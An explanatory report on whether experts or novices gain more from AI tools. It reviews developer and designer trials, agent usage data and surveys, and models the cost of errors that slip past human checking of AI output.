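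METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. It also says the refusals and missing tasks seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the trial's published data to estimate roughly how much the missing tasks and developers could have affected the result. Overall, AI made tasks in the data 6 per cent faster. On tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, it made them 12 per cent faster, compared with 5 per cent on the rest. The developer who gained most was 25 per cent faster. TFD estimated a 20 per cent speedup by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large gain, so 20 per cent is not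 a best guess. It is not an upper limit either, because the missing tasks could be more extreme than any in the data, as the 20-hour example suggests.

No simple change to the design solves all of these problems. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could also give everyone the same task, but it would be less like the developers' real work.

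### A trial with product designers

Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave all participants the same tasks in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*. They tested Figma Make, which turns written requests into working prototypes of apps and websites. All the researchers work for Figma, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

The participants were 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who help plan products but had less experience designing them. Half of each group, chosen at random, used Figma Make, while the others edited the design by hand. Everyone tried to make the same three changes to a social media app: give it a dark colour scheme, add an item to a settings menu and create a comment panel that opened with a click.

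Among participants who finished, those with AI took about 20 per cent less time on average. The product managers gained most, saving almost 23 minutes, or 35 per cent, over the three tasks, although most had never used Figma's AI features before.

The designers' results fit the idea that AI helps only when it saves more time than it takes to use. The dark colour scheme and the menu item took them only about eight minutes each, and AI made no clear difference to either. The comment panel took them about 24 minutes, and AI saved nearly eight minutes, or 26 per cent. Over all three tasks, the designers' estimated saving was seven and a half minutes in one statistical model, which was just statistically significant. In another model it was three minutes, which could easily be chance.

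The researchers timed only completed tasks, and AI raised the share of product managers who completed the comment panel by 38 percentage points. The product managers who completed it without AI were presumably the more capable ones, so the comparison of times probably understates how much AI helped product managers in general. Among designers, AI barely changed the share who completed this task.

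Everyone worked from a picture of the finished design. Stewart and colleagues note that professional projects are more ambiguous and that their requirements often change. A designer who is still working out what the result should look like may need more attempts with AI, and more time to judge whether one is good enough.

### Evidence from the agents of 2026

As of early December 2026, METR's list of research includes no newer trial of experienced developers working with and without AI. Other evidence on the latest agents is less direct. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made students more productive but harmed their understanding.

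The largest body of evidence on professionals comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) used records from tens of thousands of engineers to examine the company's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers control by typing commands. Engineers who adopted them went on to have more pull requests merged, meaning accepted into the project, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes the increase as sustained. Larridin, a technology vendor, puts it at 24 per cent in a summary of the Microsoft study. The study was not a randomised trial, so the engineers who adopted the agents may have differed from those who did not. The increase is also about the same as the 26 per cent that Cui and colleagues found for the much simpler Copilot of 2022 and 2023, but a count of pull requests cannot show whether the newer tools let people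 take on larger or harder work.

Two studies from November 2026 compare newer models with older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot cannot show how either group compares with unaided experts. Checking the work was also unusually simple, because participants could measure how long the program took to run.

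*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found a different result in everyday programming, using a 19-day suspension of Fable 5 and five model upgrades in Claude Code as natural experiments. The better models scored 5 to 18 points higher on programming benchmarks, but the researchers found no matching increase in the work that developers kept. This may be because developers still have to explain the task and read the result, even though a better model produces fewer faults to repair.

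Very large estimates of time saved deserve caution. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. By this measure, AI made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. METR's researcher considers this a soft upper limit and believes the true effect on productivity is substantially lower. Staff may have given Claude tasks that suited it, including some they would never have done by hand.

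By late 2026, experienced programmers are probably faster overall with AI on the tasks they choose to give it. The returning developers' results and the Microsoft records both suggest this, though neither reliably measures the average gain. Many programmers' refusal to work without AI is weaker evidence, since the developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down. A gain is least certain when an expert makes a short change to code they know well.

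## How being able to judge output changes what AI is worth

In the previous section's formula, we assumed that a programmer finds every fault in the AI's work and either repairs it or starts again by hand. But people miss some faults, and someone has to deal with the consequences later. Once we count those consequences, the person with the most time to save no longer always gains the most.

### The cost of an error that gets through

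Suppose it takes *g* minutes to get a piece of work from AI and *c* minutes to check it. With probability *p*, the work contains a serious error. The user catches the error with probability *d* and repairs it in *r* minutes. If the user misses it, it causes a loss, *L*, which we also measure in minutes. This might be the time colleagues spend finding the mistake and undoing its effects. The average cost of the task is then

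*g* + *c* + *p* × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

AI is worth using if this comes to less than the time the person would need alone. For now, assume that people who work without AI never make serious errors. Here are two invented workers doing the same job:

| | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed without AI | 60 min | 180 min |
| Time to get the AI's work (*g*) | 5 min | 5 min |
| Checking time (*c*) | 10 min | 20 min |
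| Chance of catching a serious error (*d*) | 90% | 40% |
| Repair time (*r*) | 20 min | 60 min |

If the AI makes a serious error in one task out of five, and each undetected error wastes 300 minutes, the expert spends an average of 5 + 10 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300), or 24.6 minutes per task, saving about 35. The beginner spends an average of 65.8 minutes, saving about 114. If an undetected error wastes 2,000 minutes instead, the expert roughly breaks even, while the beginner loses an average of about 90 minutes per task.

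The beginner lets an error through in 12 per cent of tasks and the expert in 2 per cent, so each extra minute lost to a hidden error adds six times as much to the beginner's expected loss. The two gain equally from AI when a hidden error wastes about 1,090 minutes, or 18 hours, of work. The beginner gains more if it wastes less time than that, and the expert gains more if it wastes more. AI can therefore narrow the gap between the same two people on routine work and widen it on high-stakes work, even with the same tool. Without AI, the job takes the beginner 120 minutes longer than the expert. With AI, the difference, including expected losses from hidden errors, shrinks to 41 minutes if such an error wastes 300 minutes and grows to 211 if it wastes 2,000.

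The worker may never notice the loss. Even when each hidden error wastes 2,000 minutes, the beginner spends an average of only 30 minutes on the task, including repairs, and appears to save 150. A study that stops timing when people hand in their work would record this as a large gain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes that studies report a break-even cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks with a hidden error. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but leaves hidden errors in three more tasks per hundred, it saves time overall only if each hidden error wastes less than 600 minutes. For the consultants whose problem was beyond GPT-4's abilities, Lijo puts the break-even cost at about 48 minutes.

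The example depends heavily on the assumption that unaided work is correct. If a beginner working alone made a serious error in one task out of twenty, and each error lost 2,000 minutes, working without AI would take an average of 100 minutes more per task. The beginner would then come out about ten minutes ahead with AI. Real beginners often make mistakes that nobody catches, so AI may help them even on work where errors do a lot of harm, depending on whether more errors get through with AI than without it.

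The expert's 90 per cent catch rate may also be too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. If the expert in the example caught only that share, they would lose about 181 minutes a task by using AI at the higher stakes, twice the beginner's loss, because they had less time to save. Expertise makes AI less valuable to someone if it speeds up their unaided work without helping them catch the AI's errors.

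### How checking limits the speed gain

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied a similar formula to 220 realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or preparing a sales forecast. The tasks came from OpenAI's test of the same name, which measures how well AI does professional work. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished version. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to do one, which made it 90 times as fast.

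That comparison ignores the review and any work the professional has to redo. Graders preferred GPT-5's version to a professional's in 39 per cent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the professional would redo the task from scratch in the other 61 per cent, which gives an average time of

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

So the professional would be only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5, or 1.39 times if they could keep asking for new versions until one was good enough. GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5 per cent of comparisons, would have slowed the professional down.

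These calculations understate in some ways how much time AI could save. Many of the losing versions were usable, and a professional could often have repaired a faulty one instead of starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect people to write better requests and review the results faster. Later models produce better work than GPT-5. But even a model that never failed would leave the professional with 109 minutes of review, which Lijo calculates would limit the speed gain to about 3.6 times. For a larger gain, the professional would have to review faster or skip some of the review.

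In other respects the calculations are too favourable to AI, because they assume that the reviewer notices every failure and they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other professionals rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. Even rare errors can make up most of the average cost in the formula if *L* is large enough.

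### What happens as models improve

A better model makes fewer serious errors, so *p* falls. The next table shows how many minutes each of the two invented workers saves per task. A negative number means the worker loses time.

| Tasks with a serious AI error | Cost of a hidden error | Expert saves | Beginner saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 min | 35 | 114 |
| 20% | 2,000 min | 1 | −90 |
| 5% | 2,000 min | 34 | 94 |
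| 2% | 2,000 min | 41 | 131 |
| 2% | 20,000 min | 5 | −85 |

On a given kind of task, better models move the advantage back towards the beginner, because skill at checking matters less when there are fewer errors to catch. If a hidden error leads to 2,000 minutes of lost time, reducing the error rate from 20 to 5 per cent turns the beginner's loss of 90 minutes into a gain of 94, which is much larger than the expert's gain.

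But people may respond to a better model by giving it more important work. If the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was and each hidden error costs ten times as much, as in the last row, the expert again roughly breaks even and the beginner again loses heavily. The remaining errors may also be harder to find, which would lower *d* for everyone. So as models improve, expert checking stops mattering on routine work sooner than on work where mistakes are expensive.

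People may also check a better model's work less. In Lijo's model of checking, users choose how long to look for an error. A longer search is more likely to find one, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. If a person takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one they miss, they should stop checking altogether once the AI's error rate falls below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent.

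Above that threshold, a person who knows the AI's error rate lets errors through in 0.85 per cent of tasks, however good or bad the AI is. They spend longer checking a worse model's work, which offsets its extra errors. A better model therefore makes their work faster but not more accurate. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search. Under other assumptions, the share of tasks with uncaught errors does change with the quality of the model.

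This model represents expertise as the time it takes to find an error. An expert might need five minutes and a less knowledgeable person 20. If the AI makes an error in one task out of five, the expert should check for about 16 minutes. The less knowledgeable person should check for about 35 minutes and would still miss four times as many errors, because searching for longer wouldn't be worth the time.

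Few people know how often their AI tool is wrong. According to Lijo's model, someone who thinks their tool makes a tenth as many errors as it does will save about 12 minutes of work per task but lose 33 minutes overall, once hidden errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. A user would have to check about 352 pieces of work and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent.

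Lijo tested the effect of too much trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked short financial summaries, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that only 3 per cent of the summaries were faulty, it checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of them.

People who judge the AI's error rate correctly can still check too little if someone else bears the loss from their mistakes. Suppose the beginner bears only a tenth of the 2,000-minute loss. Using AI then looks like a 126-minute saving to the beginner, but it leaves the beginner and the employer 90 minutes worse off together. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of this problem, in which workers choose whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. In the model,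 AI makes good checkers more valuable to their employer but can make poor checkers less valuable than they were without it. A more capable AI can make this worse for the poorest checkers, because they may hand over work that they would have done better themselves. These are mathematical results about rational workers, and they don't show how common such workers are.

### Knowing what to ask for and knowing whether you got it

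People often say that AI makes human judgement more valuable, using "judgement" to mean two different abilities. One is knowing what to ask for, including which problem to work on and what would count as a good answer. The other, which *d* measures, is recognising whether the AI has given a good answer.

The idea that AI raises the value of knowing what to ask for draws heavily on *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). They describe AI as a technology that lowers the price of prediction, meaning the use of information you have to produce information you don't. They use "judgement" narrowly, to mean deciding how good or bad each possible result of an action would be.

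One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. An AI system can predict the chance that the payment is fraudulent, but the bank also has to know what each kind of mistake would cost. If approving a fraudulent payment costs $500 and refusing an honest customer costs $20, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 4 per cent chance of fraud. If refusing honest customers costs $200 each because many of them leave, that threshold rises to about 29 per cent. The bank can't find out which figure is right by making its fraud predictions more accurate.

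Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction makes judgement more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult. Knowing exactly what will happen is of little use if you don't know which outcome you prefer. But in complicated situations, the effect depends on whether better predictions let a firm automate the whole decision. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only people can work out what outcomes are worth. This was reasonable before chatbots, but a language model can now suggest what losing a customer would cost a firm, although the firm still has to decide whether to accept the figure.

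Someone who asks a language model for a report uses this kind of judgement to decide which question the report should answer and how much detail it needs. If they leave such things out, the model has to guess. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their task descriptions to 42 per cent of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. In the formula, a poor request raises *p*. A user who knows what is at stake can also judge how large *L* is, and therefore how much checking the work deserves.

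Recognising a good answer takes different knowledge from deciding what outcomes are worth. Whether a report has the right sales figures is a question of fact, so checking them is closer to what Agrawal and colleagues call prediction than to what they call judgement. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other. A patient may know what side effects they would accept in return for a longer life but be unable to tell whether an AI's diagnosis is correct. A junior analyst may spot a wrong total in a forecast without knowing whether the client needs a forecast at all.

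Researchers who use AI seem to need subject knowledge both to notice subtle errors and to recognise which hypotheses are worth pursuing. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills involved, found that studies mentioned subject expertise and oversight of the AI's output more often than any other skills. These counts don't measure how much difference each skill makes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people's work should move towards specifying tasks and checking results. They see signs of this shift in experiments but barely any in employment data.

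### Twenty professionals and a missing column

An experiment at a large technology company shows how hard it can be to recognise a bad result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers to think aloud while doing the same data-science task with the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers grouped the 20 participants by how they rated their own data-science experience and skills, not by job title, so the eight experts included two product managers and a software engineer.

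The company had used the task to test job applicants. Participants had to build a prototype model to predict which employees were likely to leave, using a dataset about how people worked. They were told that the dataset had no column recording who had left, so they had to create a substitute and consider what that substitute could show.

When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in one request, it created the missing column from the same information that it then used to make predictions. Suppose it marked everyone who worked late and attended few meetings as a leaver, then trained a model to predict leavers from their working hours and meetings. The model would only be learning the agent's own rule. Its predictions could match the agent's labels about 90 per cent of the time and still give no information about who actually resigns.

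Fifteen of the 20 notebooks (documents that combine code, results and explanation) included a trained model and so could have contained this circular reasoning, and 11 of them did. Novices produced seven of those 11 and experts produced four, and none of them noticed the flaw. Only two participants recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists. Expertise seemed to help, but far from reliably, since four of the six experts who trained a model produced flawed notebooks.

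Experts and novices tended to work differently. Of the five participants who began by exploring the data and breaking the task into parts, four were experts. Six of the nine who pasted the instructions into the agent were novices. Only four people challenged the agent's method in detail, all of them experts. Some novices asked the agent to check itself instead. Two of them finished with complete notebooks, but neither discovered that their model was circular. Reading the output carefully was not enough either, as two novices who made a point of doing so each scored only 38 per cent for validity, a measure of how sound the analysis was.

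After the task, the researchers asked participants how their model worked, including what had replaced the missing column and which information the model used. Experts averaged 51 per cent and novices 22 per cent. No novice scored above 60 per cent, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the work to three additional agents and ran out of time before reading the result. Experts who left everything to the agent benefited little from their expertise.

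The people who understood their work best had usually finished less of it. The seven participants with the highest understanding scores completed an average of 30 per cent of the required work, compared with 76 per cent for the other 11 who could be scored. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but answered none of the questions about them correctly. A data scientist who answered every question correctly had completed only an eighth of the task. The notebooks of the seven who understood most scored somewhat higher for validity, averaging 62 per cent compared with 51 per cent for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

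Participants also reviewed a different, flawed analysis without AI. Seventy per cent noticed that it had wrongly excluded people who didn't use the product it was about, a mistake visible in the text. Nobody noticed that it interpreted a negative relationship when its own figures showed almost no relationship, which readers could catch only by comparing the explanation with the numbers. The chance of catching an error therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on the person, and the formula's single figure for *d* doesn't reflect this.

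The experiment is too small to establish how much expertise helps. All 20 participants came from one company, worked on one task with one agent, and rated their own expertise. Nobody did the main task without AI, so the results don't show how much AI improved performance. Participants also had only 30 minutes, while job applicants had been given several days. With more time, the experts might have finished their notebooks, and some of those who finished quickly might have gone back and found the flaw.

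## What large-scale usage data show about expertise and results

Usage records cover far more people than the experiment with 20 professionals, and the people in these records were doing work they had chosen themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. About 235,000 people used the agent in these sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and the agent carried out a series of actions after each one.

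A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and classified the kind of work, the user's apparent occupation and expertise, and how the session ended. No researcher read the conversations. In about 56 per cent of sessions, the main job was writing, fixing or testing code. In the rest, people ran software, planned changes, analysed data or wrote documents.

### Who makes the decisions

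The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

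The model also rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse. Each instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

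Much of this difference may have little to do with expertise, because experts also bring different tasks to the agent. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, the researchers found that each step up the scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41 per cent more actions and 63 per cent more output, compared with 140 per cent and over 400 per cent before adjustment.

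An expert's precise instruction can set off a long chain of actions, but so can a user leaving everything to the agent, so a long chain is not always a sign of skilful direction. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, compared with eight when the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

### The difference between novices and everyone else

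The model rated success by whether each person had achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. The strictest measure, verified success, also required solid evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The researchers excluded the roughly 8 per cent of sessions with no clear goal.

They looked separately at troubled sessions, where the transcript contained evidence of a problem such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. They counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. The rates below compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, price band and broad type of user.

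| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

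Most of the difference is between novices and people with a working knowledge of the task. Moving from novice to intermediate adds at least 13 percentage points to the rate of verified success, while further expertise adds at most five. On the looser measure, experts barely outperform intermediate users. These results give little support to the popular claim that AI mainly benefits the top people in a field.

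However, the measures of success may be too coarse to show what mastery adds. A program that passes its tests counts as a success whether it is well designed or barely adequate. An expert might get a much better program from the same agent, and the session would be rated no higher.

Recovery from trouble is also hard to compare. Experts got into trouble less often, and the tasks in their troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as those in novices' troubled sessions, judging by the price of similar jobs on a freelance marketplace. The researchers compared sessions in the same price band, but price is only a rough guide to difficulty. If experts still faced harder problems within each band, the table understates their advantage.

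A background in programming mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other occupations. The rates of at least partial success were 89 and 88 per cent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success, perhaps because they are good at delegating or because they more often tell Claude when they have got what they asked for.

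The result suggests that people who understand a problem can now get working code for it without having trained as programmers. This doesn't mean a lawyer with Claude Code can do a software engineer's job. The lawyer may want a short script to search a folder of contracts, while the engineer may be changing a product that thousands of people use. Lawyers who try a programming agent are also probably more comfortable with technology than most of their colleagues.

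Software workers and others both became more successful over the seven months, but the gap between them stayed at about five points. Anthropic suggests that if the advantage of expertise shrinks in future data, models may be starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. The records end before the release of Claude Fable 5, so they cannot show whether this has begun with the latest models.

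### Two ratings from one transcript

The same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, which could make the ratings correlate even if expertise and success are unrelated. When a session goes smoothly, Claude has little reason to correct the user, so the user may look more expert. A knowledgeable user may look confused in a session that goes badly, because they repeat instructions or change direction.

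The definitions of expertise and verified success also overlap. What users ask Claude to verify affects their expertise rating, and passing tests count as evidence of success. Suppose novices and experts both get what they want in 60 per cent of sessions, but half of the experts' successes end with a passing test or other solid evidence, compared with a quarter of the novices'. The verified success rates would then be 30 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for novices, close to the real figures, even though both groups succeeded equally often.

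This probably isn't the full explanation, because novices also did worse on the looser measure, which doesn't require solid evidence. They failed completely in 23 per cent of sessions, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for users rated intermediate or above. But the looser measure depends entirely on the model's judgement. Anthropic checked some of the model's other classifications against automatic logs and found code changes in over 90 per cent of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. Such logs cannot confirm that a user is an expert. A stronger study would test users' knowledge separately and ask outside specialists to judge the finished work.

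Even perfect ratings would not show how much AI improves people's results, because they only measure how well people do with it. The average user contributed fewer than two sessions, so the study mostly compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn.

The researchers also could not see whether anyone used the results after the session ended, and they left out automated uses of Claude Code, which make up a substantial share of its activity. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in finding that it works well in every major occupation and does not replace expert knowledge. The figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them against the private transcripts.

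### What programmers accept and what they produce

*What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary by the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes a study of Cursor's coding agent by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, the first group merged 39 per cent more code changes a week than expected from the comparison with the other eight. Programmers did not undo significantly more of those changes over the following six months.

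This is an estimate of gain, but it rests on only eight comparison organisations. It covers whole organisations, so it doesn't show whether experienced or inexperienced programmers produced the increase. Sarkar's evidence on experience comes from a different measure, the share of the agent's code that programmers accepted. An extra 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6 per cent higher acceptance rate, even after Sarkar accounted for role, industry and seniority. With the older completion tools, less experienced programmers accepted more suggestions than experienced ones.

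Sarkar's explanation is that people get more from agents when they can specify a task clearly and evaluate the result. More experienced programmers were slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of what the agent wrote. Sarkar thinks agents may shift programmers' work from typing code to giving instructions and evaluating the output, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025).

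But acceptance rates are weak evidence of who gains most. People may accept more code because they asked for it clearly or because they checked it less carefully. Designers accepted the agent's code 14 per cent more often than software engineers did, though they are unlikely to have known more about programming. They may have asked for simpler things, or missed faults that an engineer would have caught. The experienced programmers in METR's first trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions, partly because they knew their projects' standards so well.

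Daniotti and colleagues examined how much code programmers produced. To identify which code AI had written, they trained a program to distinguish it from human code. For examples of both, they collected functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written, many of them in 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in words, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then ran the trained program on functions that programmers had added to public Python projects from 2019 to 2024.

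They then used an equation of this form:

log(*commits* + 1) = *β* × *AI share* + *programmer* + *quarter* + *error*

*AI share* is the proportion of a programmer's functions that AI wrote. The *programmer* and *quarter* terms control for fixed differences between people and for changes that affected everyone at once, so *β* reflects whether the same person made more commits when AI wrote more of their code.

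By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Moving from no AI use to this rate was associated with 3.6 per cent more commits on average. Senior programmers, whose commits rose by 6.2 per cent, accounted for all of this increase.

The newer programmers benefited less even though they used AI more. AI wrote 37 per cent of the code of people who had just joined GitHub and 27 per cent of the code of its longest-standing users, so lack of access can't easily explain the difference in benefit. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior programmers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but they did not measure this. Another possible explanation is that beginners use AI to learn, which wouldn't immediately show up as extra commits.

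In an earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) also warn that their method is not ideal for establishing cause and effect. Their program sometimes mistakes human code for AI code and vice versa, which tends to make the estimated gains too small. If it makes more mistakes with beginners' code, it could understate beginners' gains more than senior programmers' gains.

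The trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft covered some of the same years and found larger gains among junior developers. The difference may come from how much freedom people had to choose their work. A junior developer at a large company usually has a manager to assign useful tasks and colleagues to review the code. Contributors to public projects often have to decide for themselves what is worth doing, which may favour experienced people. Neither study tested this explanation.

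### Better and worse businesses in Kenya

A field experiment in Kenya measured gains more directly. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly chose which of 640 small-business owners could get business advice from a GPT-4 assistant, and measured the effect on revenues and profits over five months.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the journal version of the study by Otis and colleagues, reports no detectable average effect. But the assistant lowered the performance of businesses that had been doing badly by nearly 10 per cent, and may have raised the performance of those that had been doing well by over 15 per cent. The two effects differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations.

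The stronger and weaker owners seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow. This fits the expected-cost model, in which AI can harm people who fail to recognise its bad suggestions. The explanations based on programming agents, by contrast, put more weight on giving clear instructions.

Past business performance is only a rough measure of expertise, though. A successful owner may have better judgement, but may also have more savings, a better location or more reliable suppliers, and so be able to follow advice that a struggling owner can't. The experiment also used a 2023 model, and a newer one might give less harmful advice, which would help the weaker owners most.

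### Who reports saving time

For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, in summer 2026. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Only 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the reported hours saved. Reported savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

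The survey's figures suggest that people with more education save more time both because they are more likely to use AI and because they are more likely to benefit when they do. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74 per cent used AI at least monthly and 59 per cent saved at least an hour a week, or about 80 per cent of the users. Among high school graduates, 30 per cent used it and 20 per cent saved that much time, or about two-thirds of the users.

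If high school graduates had used AI as widely as workers with graduate degrees, and two-thirds of the users had still saved an hour or more, about 49 per cent of all high school graduates would have saved that much time. That would close roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in how many people use AI rather than in how often users save time. But getting more people to use AI wouldn't necessarily produce these savings, because some non-users may have jobs with few tasks that suit it.

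The type of work matters. In information technology, 74 per cent of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26 per cent in health care and social assistance and 20 per cent in hospitality. An excellent nurse may save less time than an average programmer simply because AI can't take over much of a nurse's work. Training may also matter. Among AI users with formal training from their employer, 83 per cent saved at least an hour, compared with 67 per cent of those without it, though employers may have trained the people whose jobs suited AI best.

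Besides knowing more, senior people often have more freedom to choose which tasks they do and which they hand to AI, and they may be able to leave some of the checking to others. Time savings also don't simply rise with years of experience. The share of workers who saved at least an hour a week was 39 per cent among those aged 25 to 44, 28 per cent among those aged 45 to 64 and 25 per cent among those under 25.

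Lazer and colleagues surveyed a non-random online sample, although they weighted it to match the population. The survey also relied on people's own estimates of how much time they had saved, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial. If senior workers overestimate their time savings more than junior workers do, the survey exaggerates the advantage of seniority.

### Economists with and without assistants

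*Equalizing or Polarizing?*, by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang, examines AI's effect on academic economists' output by combining NBER records of papers and publications with signs of AI-assisted writing in the texts and a survey of 227 economists. According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap*, they found only weak evidence of an average effect on the number of working papers. But greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller gap in output between economists with and without research assistants, and a larger gap between senior and junior economists.

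Jiang and Wang's explanation is that AI does some of the work of carrying out a research project, such as tasks an economist might otherwise give to an assistant. Economists without assistants therefore gain help that others already had. As this work becomes easier, knowing which projects are worth pursuing becomes more valuable, which favours senior researchers. In their model, gaps between researchers may narrow at first and then widen if AI gets better at conceptual work.

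As with the programmers on GitHub, the junior economists used AI more than their senior colleagues, and they were also more likely to use agents. Jiang and Wang therefore attribute the wider gap to how much people benefited from AI rather than to who had adopted it. But senior economists may have more unfinished projects, more co-authors and better-known names. If AI helps them finish old projects, their output could rise quickly even if they are no better at judging what the AI produces.

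Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) found the opposite pattern in neighbouring fields. They compared social and behavioural scientists who had adopted generative AI with similar scientists who had not, before and after adoption. Adopters published considerably more papers, and early-career scientists gained the most. Like the economists without assistants, early-career scientists may have had less help to begin with. AI may make up for that lack of help without replacing experience.

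## When experts judge AI output badly, and whether AI use weakens their skill

The expected-cost formula represents a person's skill at checking by one number, *d*, the chance of catching a serious error. But people who check AI output can also reject correct answers. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 patients out of 100 correctly. A doctor who reviews its answers corrects six of the ten mistakes, but also overrules nine of the correct diagnoses. Together they get 87 right, three fewer than the AI alone.

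If *p* is the share of AI answers that are wrong and *f* is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects, the review improves the results only if

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

When the AI is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of its errors can reject up to about 6.7 per cent of its right answers before the review makes the results worse. When the AI is wrong one time in fifty, that limit falls to about 1.2 per cent. Experts therefore have to overrule a more accurate model much more sparingly.

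### Discounting good advice

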